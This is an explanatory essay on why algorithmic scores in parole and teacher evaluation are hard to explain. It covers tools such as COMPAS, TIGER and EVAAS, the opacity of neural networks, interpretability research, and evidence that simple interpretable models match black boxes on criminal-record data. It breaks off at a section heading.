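# Explaining opaque AI decisions in parole, teacher evaluation and other high-stakes settings

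## Parole scores, teacher scores and what people ask to have explained

An algorithmic decision is one in which a computed score played some part. Explaining it means giving an account of it to someone it affects or someone who has to answer for it. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers all work on the subject, and much of their debate concerns two kinds of decision in the United States. One is parole, where a board considers whether to release a prisoner early and has an estimate of the prisoner's chance of reoffending in the file. The other is teacher evaluation, where a school district or state rates teachers using their pupils' test results.

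The estimate in the parole file comes from a *risk assessment tool*, a model or points scale that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Prison Legal News reported in 2016 that these tools calculated risk points for the board from questionnaires, which ranged from a dozen questions to more than a hundred. At the time, at least 15 states required their corrections systems to use computerised assessments. Boards have differed over how to use the result. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on Louisiana's board until 2024, told ProPublica in 2025 that he cared more about a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed programmes than the score, and would not turn someone down for a moderate one. Some of his colleagues refused anyone rated moderate or high.

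Teacher scores come from a *value-added model*, which uses statistics to estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. It compares how a teacher's pupils did with how pupils with similar earlier results usually do, and attributes the difference to the teacher. States now use these models. SAS (2026), the software company, describes one used for a teacher merit award in Utah. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas VAM* offers districts value-added results for each teacher, and Education Analytics' *South Carolina Teacher VA Technical Report* (2025) describes the model for that state's schools.

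A parole score forecasts whether someone will be arrested again, so we can later check it for the people the board releases. But nobody directly observes a teacher's effect on test scores, so nobody can compare the estimate with the true value.

### An invented parole tool

A *model* here is a rule that turns facts about a case, called *features*, into a number. Features might include age or the number of earlier convictions. Statisticians fit the rule to *training data*, which are records of past cases with known features and outcomes. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes a scale for defendants awaiting trial that was developed from the records of 2,831 people charged with felonies in Kent County, Michigan. The developers of Louisiana's parole tool, who worked at Louisiana State University (LSU), had 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from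 the state's prisons, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021).

Real formulas are often secret or cluttered, so it is easier to start with a small invented one. Suppose a parole board uses a tool with three features:

log-odds of rearrest = −1.0 + 0.3 × (prior convictions) + 0.8 × (1 if parole was ever revoked, otherwise 0) − 0.04 × (age − 30)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They can take any value, negative or positive, so the model can add up the features' contributions to get them. If the sum is L, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−L), which lies between 0 and 1. A model of this form is a *logistic regression*, and the multipliers (0.3, 0.8 and −0.04) are its weights. Fitting it means choosing the weights that make the outcomes in the training data as probable as possible.

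Suppose an applicant is 45, with five prior convictions and one revocation. The convictions add 1.5, the revocation adds 0.8, and the fifteen years above 30 subtract 0.6. Adding these to the starting value of −1.0 gives 0.7. The odds of rearrest are e^0.7, about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. This percentage is the applicant's *score*. The board has set a *cut-off* of 50% and treats everyone above it as high risk, so it turns him down.

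Anyone with a calculator can also work out what each weight does. One more conviction multiplies the odds by about 1.35, a revocation multiplies them by 2.2, and each extra year of age lowers them by about 4%. This is an *interpretable model*, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from inputs to output.

The 67% describes a group of people with this man's record. The model predicts that about 67 out of every 100 of them will be rearrested, but it can't identify which 67. The board chose the cut-off, which did not come from the data. If it had chosen 70%, he would have passed with the same score.

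### What the contested tools are made of

Three tools come up repeatedly in disputes over such scores. COMPAS is a commercial package of risk and needs scales that criminal justice agencies across the United States have used. Northpointe (now equivant) first developed it in 1998. TIGER is a risk assessment tool that Louisiana's corrections department and LSU researchers built to match prisoners with services. Eligibility for parole in Louisiana now depends on it. EVAAS is the family of value-added models that SAS sells to states and school districts.

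Judging by their makers' descriptions, these tools are much more ordinary than neural networks, the many-layered models behind chatbots and image recognition, though people often discuss the two as if they were the same.

COMPAS is the clearest case. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) prints the equation for the violent recidivism scale, but not the numerical weights. The score is a weighted sum, much like the invented tool's, of five features: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education. The pretrial scale that Stanford Law School examined is also a weighted sum, with eight inputs. Outside researchers have disputed whether age enters the violence scale linearly, as the printed equation implies, but even with a curved age term the formula would be fairly short.

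COMPAS then ranks the raw score against a reference group and shows officials a decile from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 usually counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 is therefore a rank within that group, not an 80% probability. In a study of probation cases by DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, the share of people rearrested rose from 9.1% in the lowest decile to 64.1% in the highest. It was 53.8% for the high-risk group overall, so nearly half of the people labeled high risk were not rearrested during the study.

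The evidence on TIGER is weaker. LSU quotes Tim Reling, a researcher on the project, mentioning logistic regression, but he was speaking in 2021 about new versions for men and women that were still in development. The features ProPublica lists are consistent with a regression or a points scale. They include the crimes a prisoner committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. TIGER is therefore probably a conventional statistical model, but this evidence doesn't establish the exact form of the score now in use.

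SAS has published the equations for EVAAS, which uses linear mixed models, a relative of ordinary regression. The models' only inputs are pupils' test scores, and SAS calls the Utah version "regression-based".

R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* also observed that the algorithms then used across criminal justice were fairly simple and did not rely on advanced neural networks. A person could work out most of them by hand, including the Public Safety Assessment that New Jersey used before trial.

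### Three sources of opacity

So hard mathematics cannot be the main reason people find these scores impenetrable. A decision is *opaque* to a person who cannot find out or follow the grounds for it, so a score may be opaque to the prisoner but clear to the statistician who built the tool. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* traces opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of what machine learning produces. Chesterman's *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020) draws nearly the same distinctions and gives a remedy for each, but it uses the word "complex" differently. Chesterman calls a system "complex" when it takes a specialist to understand it, and "naturally opaque" when even a specialist cannot explain its workings in terms a human can grasp. From here on, "complexity" has Burrell's meaning, which is close to Chesterman's natural opacity.

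Secrecy is the easiest of these to see in COMPAS. According to the Stanford Law School factsheet, equivant said that the pretrial scale's features were public but that only licensed users and "stakeholders" could have the weights. Two California counties used the scale, but equivant would not name them because its contracts forbade it. When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and cited his COMPAS scores as a reason, neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the software had calculated them. Secrecy also leads outsiders to make mistakes. An article in the journal *Science Advances* in January 2018 described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* replied that the risk assessment had six, and that most of the 137 items measured a person's needs and did not enter the prediction. Such a dispute would be unlikely if the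 formula were published. The remedy is disclosure, which a court can order, as Chesterman points out.

Publishing a scoring method does little for people who cannot understand it. SAS sets out EVAAS in matrix notation, which most teachers cannot read. Even the one-line formula for the invented parole tool has to be explained to anyone who does not know log-odds. Calvin Alexander, a Louisiana prisoner who lost his chance of parole over a TIGER score, left school in the fourth grade and cannot read or write, so a fellow prisoner had to write down his answers to reporters' questions. An expert can help in such cases, as can a plain-language description from someone who understands the model.

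Complexity is different because even experts cannot explain the decision. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. Neither a court order nor an expert witness would have produced the reasons. For such systems, Chesterman argues, the choice is between finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions will go unexplained, and keeping machines out of some decisions altogether. COMPAS and EVAAS do not pose this problem in anything like this form, and on the available evidence neither does TIGER. A legislature that wanted to make them more transparent would mostly have to deal with trade secrets and people's limited understanding of statistics.

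### Four questions inside one request

Someone who says "explain this decision" may be asking how the tool works in general, why it gave this output, whether the output is correct, or whether it is right to base the decision on that output. A good answer to one of these questions may not help someone who was asking another.

The public typically wants to know how the tool works in general, and legislators and reporters ask on its behalf. Prisoners ask too. Alexander, who was 70 when Louisiana cancelled his hearing because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, told ProPublica that prisoners had "no idea of how they come up with these scores". The answer consists of the features, weights, training data and cut-off, and is the same for everybody. For the invented tool, the formula and the figure of 50% provide most of that answer.

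Both the applicant and the official who has to act on the tool's output usually want to know why it gave that output. Northpointe evidently heard this question often from probation officers, since the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* has a section on scores that look wrong to them. It describes a hypothetical man of 51 whose five earlier arrests for violence or weapons put him in the top decile for history of violence. His score for the risk of future violence is only 3, because he was first arrested at 33 and has no record of noncompliance, and because age carries a lot of weight in the equation. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, the score would be 8. The company tells staff using the tool to expect to disagree with its score in about one case in ten, and to override it when they do.

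For the 45-year-old before the invented board, the reasons are the 1.5, the 0.8 and the −0.6. He will probably also want *recourse*, meaning something he can do to get a different outcome later. He has almost none under the formula, because his convictions and revocation will not change and age alone will not bring him under the cut-off until he is 63. Alexander was in much the same position and had been told that nothing he did would change his score.

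When someone challenges a decision, a court will want to know whether the output is correct, but the question can come up well before that. At a parole hearing in 2021, Alvin Roche', a member of Louisiana's board, asked a prisoner named Alonzo Allen about his moderate TIGER rating: "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, worked as a truck driver and had kept to the terms of his parole. This cannot show that the rating was wrong, because a person at moderate risk may still stay out of trouble.

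"Correct" also covers two separate properties. A score has *verifiability* if an outsider can check that it was calculated correctly, for example whether the applicant really has five convictions, whether the clerk entered the right age, and whether the sum comes to 0.7. *Validity* is the degree to which a score measures or predicts what it is said to. A correctly calculated score can still be invalid. The COMPAS pretrial scale was developed using data on defendants in one Michigan county, all of whom had been released, and its developers warned that the results might not carry over to other places. Yet the two counties that used it were in California, and equivant told Stanford Law School that it knew of no published study of the scale's performance beyond the company's own development work.

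The remaining question is whether it is right to decide by the score at all. Answering it requires a *justification*, which shows that these are the right grounds for the decision, as distinct from an account of what caused the output. The public asks for justifications, and so do courts when a constitution or a statute is at stake. Keith Jones, who served on Louisiana's board from 2018 to 2020, objected that prisoners had no control over a score that took away the board's authority. "Why have a parole board?" he asked. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, objected that using employment history makes poorer people less eligible for parole than richer ones. Both objections would stand even if the score were calculated correctly and every weight were published.

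Chesterman distinguishes three problems with opaque decisions. They may be inferior, because nobody can scrutinise and improve them. They may be impermissible, because they rest on something like race, which a judge could not lawfully use however well it predicted. Or they may be illegitimate, because in some settings the process matters as much as the result. Better statistics could in principle fix only the first problem. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided trials show they work, but in Chesterman's view a court owes each person an assessment of the individual case, with reasons that a higher court can examine for error.

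## Why a model with many layers is hard to explain

The invented parole tool is easy to explain because it only adds up the effects of its inputs. One more conviction raises the log-odds by 0.3 whether the applicant is 25 or 60, and whether or not a board ever revoked his parole. In a neural network, the effect of one more conviction can depend on the applicant's age and parole history.

### From a weighted sum to a network

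A network still starts from weighted sums. Each *unit*, or neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the sum, z. A common choice is max(0, z), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Units that take the same inputs form a *layer*. Each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and a final sum produces the score.

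The non-linear step lets a unit stay at zero until a particular combination of features appears. Without it, a hundred layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

A network with one such unit is enough to show the difficulty. Let a be 1 if a board has ever revoked the applicant's parole and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if he was young at his first arrest and 0 otherwise.

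risk = 0.2 + 0.5 × max(0, a + b − 1)

| Earlier revocation (a) | Young at first arrest (b) | Unit's output | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

An applicant with both factors has a risk of 0.7. Without the revocation his risk would be 0.2, so the revocation's effect is 0.5. The same reasoning gives his age at first arrest an effect of 0.5 too. These effects add up to 1.0, but someone with neither factor already has a risk of 0.2, so the two factors together raise the risk by only 0.5. If we start from someone with neither factor and add them one at a time, the first makes no difference and the second adds the full 0.5, whichever comes first. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, would give each factor 0.25, but adding or removing one factor never changes anybody's risk by 0.25.

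Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A model with an interaction can still be easy to explain. "You are high risk because you have both" explains this network completely, and most prisoners could follow it. But a list of each feature's separate contribution no longer works as an explanation. Ordinary regressions can also contain interactions, but a statistician usually chooses which ones to include. A network learns its own during training, and even twenty yes-or-no features can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

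Adding layers makes a model harder to explain, because later layers can combine factors that earlier layers have already combined. Let h be the first unit's output, and let c be 1 if the applicant was out of work when the police arrested him and 0 otherwise. A unit in the next layer that computes max(0, h + c − 1) is active only for people with all three factors. If it adds 0.5 to the risk, removing any one factor removes the whole 0.5, so the three effects measured this way add up to 1.5. After ten layers, a unit may depend on a condition too complicated for anyone to state in a sentence.

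### A patchwork of formulas

As long as no unit in a network that uses max(0, z) switches between zero and positive, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum, and anyone with access can read off its weights. This seems to make the network easy to explain, but when a feature changes enough to switch a unit, a different weighted sum applies. Mathematicians call each range of inputs with its own weighted sum a *linear region*. If a and b could take values between 0 and 1, the two-factor network would have two linear regions. Its output would be a constant 0.2 where a + b is at most 1, and 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.3 where a + b is greater than 1.

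The number of patches can grow very fast as a network gets deeper. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) constructs a network with a single input and four units per layer that has 4^L patches after L layers, so ten layers, with forty units in total, produce more than a million. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the maximum number of patches grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of units in each layer.

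Those figures are maximums, though, and networks in practice seem to come nowhere near them. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the average number of regions that a straight line crosses through the possible inputs of an untrained network grows only in proportion to the number of units. The paper's theory and experiments suggest that the count stays far below exponential after training too. The exponential figures are therefore a poor measure of how opaque a real network is. But a large network may still have millions of units, and the weights that correctly describe its decision about a man of 45 may be wrong for the same man at 46.

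### Different reasons for the same score

The features in a criminal record tend to go together, and this causes trouble for any model. Suppose that in the training data, nearly everyone with an earlier revocation was also young at first arrest, and nearly everyone without one was not. Then three formulas fit the data almost equally well:

- 0.2 + 0.5 × max(0, a + b − 1)
- 0.2 + 0.25a + 0.25b
- 0.2 + 0.5a

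All three give 0.2 to people with neither factor and 0.7 to people with both, but they imply different reasons for the 0.7. They also give different risks for the rare man with a revocation who was first arrested at 40: 0.2, 0.45 or 0.7. With a cut-off of 50%, only the last formula rejects him. Simple regressions have this problem too, but it is worse for a flexible network because training could have produced many more formulas. Having more possible formulas is also a reason to hope that a simple one is among the good ones.

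Two networks can even agree about every possible applicant and still work differently. Here is another way to produce the table above:

risk = 0.2 + 0.5a − 0.5 × max(0, a − b)

This network adds 0.5 for any revocation, then subtracts it again if the applicant was not young at first arrest. Its one unit detects applicants who had a revocation but were not young at first arrest, whereas the unit in the original network detects those who had a revocation and were young at first arrest. Both networks give every applicant the same score, so no test of the outputs could distinguish them. Explaining how a score came about requires examining the network's internal calculations, and the explanation depends on which version the agency installed.

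Models without layers can also be opaque in this way. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions, and two questions are enough to reproduce the table: did a board ever revoke his parole, and if so, was he young at first arrest? A *tree ensemble* adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. If it has 500 trees with six questions each per applicant, scoring one applicant takes 3,000 questions. Each tree has up to 64 endpoints, each with a number attached. A patient reader can follow any one tree but can't keep the whole sum in mind. Still, every question in an ensemble is about something with a name, such as age or convictions, while the quantities inside a deep network have no labels.

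### Concepts that have no neuron, or no name

The obvious way to label a neuron is by what activates it, which is often several things with no apparent connection. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and the main explanation for them has been *superposition*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, one for each concept.

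Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. One concept activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both. When both neurons are active, the input could contain the third concept or the first two together. If all three concepts are rare, the first two will hardly ever coincide, so the ambiguity matters little. Thousands of neurons allow a great many combinations that barely interfere with one another. In such a *distributed* representation, there may be no neuron for, say, unstable employment, and an inspector can learn very little from the activity of any single neuron.

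*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced the effect in small artificial networks and argued that it would probably carry over to real ones, with less confidence about the details. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped to find some of that evidence. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two have in common, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026). In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job and that only 2–4% remained unexplained. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as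 separate poles.)

Shone and Dunlap (2026) give some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron that was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, was promoting the word "John" in both cases.

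Superposition may also exist outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information from layer to layer. In that case, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers could not simply read the weights like a computer program, even with a perfect list of the network's concepts. The connections between concepts would have to pass through this narrow channel, so some large weights would link concepts that are never related in practice.

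Even if every neuron in a model had a clear label, a full explanation of how the model handles a single word could still list hundreds of thousands of neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a Qwen model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

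Some of the concepts a model uses may have no name in any human language. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, by giving them board positions to solve instead of verbal explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas, though it was hard to judge how fully. Unlike a grandmaster, a parole board that has to give written reasons can't use an idea it is unable to state.

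### What researchers have managed to trace

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the effort to work out how a network computes its outputs by examining its internals. Much of the recent work builds on the *attribution graph*, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

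Because the neurons seemed too tangled to read, the researchers trained a substitute that reproduces the output of the model's neuron layers using 30 million learned components, only a few of which are active at a time. These components, called "features", represent concepts the substitute has learned, such as "Texas", rather than inputs like age. The researchers label them by looking at the text that activates them. To study one prompt, they add correction terms wherever the substitute differs from the original, and hold fixed the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between words. Each component's input is then again a sum of contributions from earlier ones, much as in the parole tool. The graph shows those contributions, and the researchers delete the weak ones and group similar components by hand.

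The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" components activating "Texas" ones, which combined with "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route to the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed "Texas" in the original model and activated "California" in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, because the graph predicted the effect of changing it.

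Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the substitute, without corrections, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Trimming a graph typically removes nine-tenths of its nodes and loses 20% of the behavior explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can remain. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one word to another. The corrected substitute matches the original's output exactly on the prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may reach that output by different mechanisms, as the two parole networks do.

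Later work has reduced the resources the method needs and extended it to other models. Anthropic (2025) released tools for drawing the graphs on openly available models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons gave explanations as compact as those from learned components, which may make the substitute unnecessary. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and describes each group in plain language. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to image generators, though each graph explains only one component at one place and one step, not a whole picture. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably finds the concepts the model uses in its reasoning.

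Estimates of how much of a large model people now understand differ widely. Responding to Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put the figure at less than 0.01% for the best models, Newsroom America reports. His figure is a judgement, not a measurement. It doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know what nearly every neuron mainly does and still have almost no idea how the neurons work together to produce a particular answer. Tigges and colleagues have since shown that short descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire on a given passage as opposed to random text. This supports Cammarata's claim about single neurons but mostly doesn't address Hilton's complaint about the whole model.

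Two leading teams have stopped treating full understanding as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could make measurable progress. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now puts more effort into catching misbehavior by AI models and finding its causes. Investigating misbehavior this way comes closer than the Dallas example to explaining a particular decision, because it involves finding what in the situation led the model to act as it did, but its purpose is to help developers make models safer.

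None of this work has produced reasons for an official decision about a person. An attribution graph explains one token of output, so a 300-word parole recommendation written by a language model would need several hundred graphs. At the 2025 success rate, most of them would not be very useful.

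## Whether an interpretable model has to be less accurate

A parole board could avoid most of these difficulties by choosing a model that people can read. The evidence suggests that such a model loses little or no accuracy on tables of criminal records, although the loss is large for some other kinds of data. The usual objection to simpler models is that they make more mistakes, which in parole would mean keeping more people in prison who would have stayed out of trouble and freeing more who go on to commit crimes.

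### Counting mistakes

The *share correct* is the percentage of people for whom a model's prediction came true. If one model is right for 67% of applicants and another for 65%, the second makes 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. This measure gives equal weight to wrongly refusing someone and wrongly releasing someone, and it changes with the cut-off.

*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person whom the police arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person whom they did not. It can be calculated without choosing a cut-off. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

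Suppose three people with a new arrest had scores of 80%, 67% and 40%, and two people without one had 45% and 20%. Pairing each person who had a new arrest with each person who didn't gives six pairs. The person with the arrest has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cut-off of 50%, the model classifies four of the five people correctly. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduces that to three, but the AUC stays the same. For comparison, equivant describes an AUC of 0.70 as the increasingly accepted standard for criminal justice tools.

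The share of correct predictions can also make a model look good when the outcome is rare. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined a group of defendants, 11% of whom were arrested again for a violent crime. COMPAS was right about 89% of them, but predicting that no one would be arrested for a violent crime would also have been right about 89%.

### The trade-off and Rudin's case against it

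The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict in prediction. DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated the same idea with a chart in its 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized the chart for having no data behind it and no units on its axes.

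Rudin argues that logistic regression and short lists of rules usually predict about as well as neural networks and tree ensembles when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of convictions, and have been carefully prepared. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO gives this some support. The organisers told entrants to build a *black box*, a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the two kinds of model performed equally well on FICO's data.

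Interpretability can improve accuracy by helping analysts find problems in their data. Researchers who compare algorithms usually run them all on one fixed table, but an analyst on a real project looks at the results, finds something odd, corrects the data and tries again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. The choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

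Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case of this kind in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records, because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home might have sent home the patients who needed that care. Caruana's team used an *additive model*, which works like the invented parole tool except that a curve can replace each weight. Doctors can see how the model treats asthma and correct it. The additive model also predicted about as well as the black boxes the team tried.

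Rudin's last premise is that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute for using an interpretable model, because a separate explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. If it never did, it could replace the black box. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

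The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since a buyer needs that figure to know whether there is a trade-off. The case for the stronger rule depends on how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she accepts that there may be some. She also admits that interpretable models take more skill and computing time to build, and that a company would struggle to charge for each use of a formula anyone can copy.

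### COMPAS and its simple rivals

Much of the evidence comes from ProPublica's records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which include their COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 and their arrests over the next two years. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used these records to compare COMPAS's predictions with those of members of the public and a very simple model. The company equivant disputed this article's count of 137 inputs to COMPAS.

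Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants, including age, sex, current charge and earlier offenses. After each prediction, participants learned whether they had been right. They were right 62% of the time on average, according to Lin and colleagues. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that pooling the answers about each defendant raised this to 67%, which is not statistically significantly different from COMPAS's 65.2%.

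The simple models are more relevant to the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression using the seven facts that participants saw was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A regression using only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

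equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested the two-feature model on the same sample, which can make a model look better than it is. The company also took the result as good news, because it showed COMPAS performing up to standard. The worry about testing is reasonable in general, but a model with two weights and thousands of cases has very little room to memorise accidents in the data. A test in another county would still be worth having.

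Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. They then made the task more like a court's. For violent rearrest, people who received no feedback were right only 60% of the time, against 89% for COMPAS. In another dataset, participants saw ten more facts about each person, such as work history and drug use. The half of the group that people rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half that a logistic regression rated riskiest contained 80%. Researchers from the earlier study contested the new results, Scientific American reported. Whichever side is right, the results are no argument for black boxes, because the model that beat people was a weighted sum. They do show that two features can be too few when better information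 is available.

A weighted sum still takes some arithmetic. Elaine Angelino and colleagues built something simpler with an algorithm called CORELS, which they describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). Rudin, who worked on it too, prints the whole model for Broward County:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
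- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The 45-year-old with five convictions fails on the third line, and he could check this himself. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS can also prove that no other list of the same kind has a lower total, and on these data it took less than a minute. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on cases it had not seen. When the researchers allowed only age and prior offenses, and repeated the search on ten overlapping portions of the data, they got the same list every time, so it was not a fluke of one sample.

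Short models also leave less room for clerical errors. Rudin calculates that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of forms with over 130 entries will contain a mistake. That overstates the danger to the risk score, since most of the entries do not affect it. But equivant's "six inputs" understates it, because several of those inputs are scales built from many answers. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) counts 26 questionnaire items and two ages in the violence score. At the same error rate, about a quarter of the forms would have a mistake in an entry that affects the score, compared with about 3% for a rule list that needs three facts.

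The main purpose of that article was to infer the COMPAS formula from the outside. According to the documentation, only the two age terms can lower the score, so someone with no record before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the age terms were linear, as the printed equation implies, a plot of everyone's score against age would have a straight bottom edge. In Broward County it was curved. Rudin and colleagues estimated that each year of age takes 0.056 off the raw general score up to about age 33, 0.032 between 33 and 50, and 0.021 after that.

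After three researchers subtracted the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the rest of the score. They also found people with long records and the lowest possible score, which could mean that someone had entered the data wrongly. They could not be sure, because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. Reaching a conjecture about the formula took them a good deal of ingenuity, although the formula would fit on one page.

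These results count against COMPAS more than against complex models, because the studies mostly compare a secret simple model based on many questions with public ones based on few. The records also have faults. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica put together its two-year datasets, and *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that pretrial risk datasets can contain many measurement errors.

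### A contest among 160 teams

The Fragile Families Challenge tested complex methods more directly. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams detailed records from a long-running study of American families and asked them to predict six withheld outcomes. Three were yes-or-no events: eviction, a layoff and job training. Teams could use any method, and many used machine learning.

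Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique a team used. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been so hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024).

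A complex model can be more accurate than a simple one only if it finds useful patterns that the simple one misses, and the 160 teams found very few. Parole similarly involves predicting an event in someone's life from a file.

### Why a good simple model often exists

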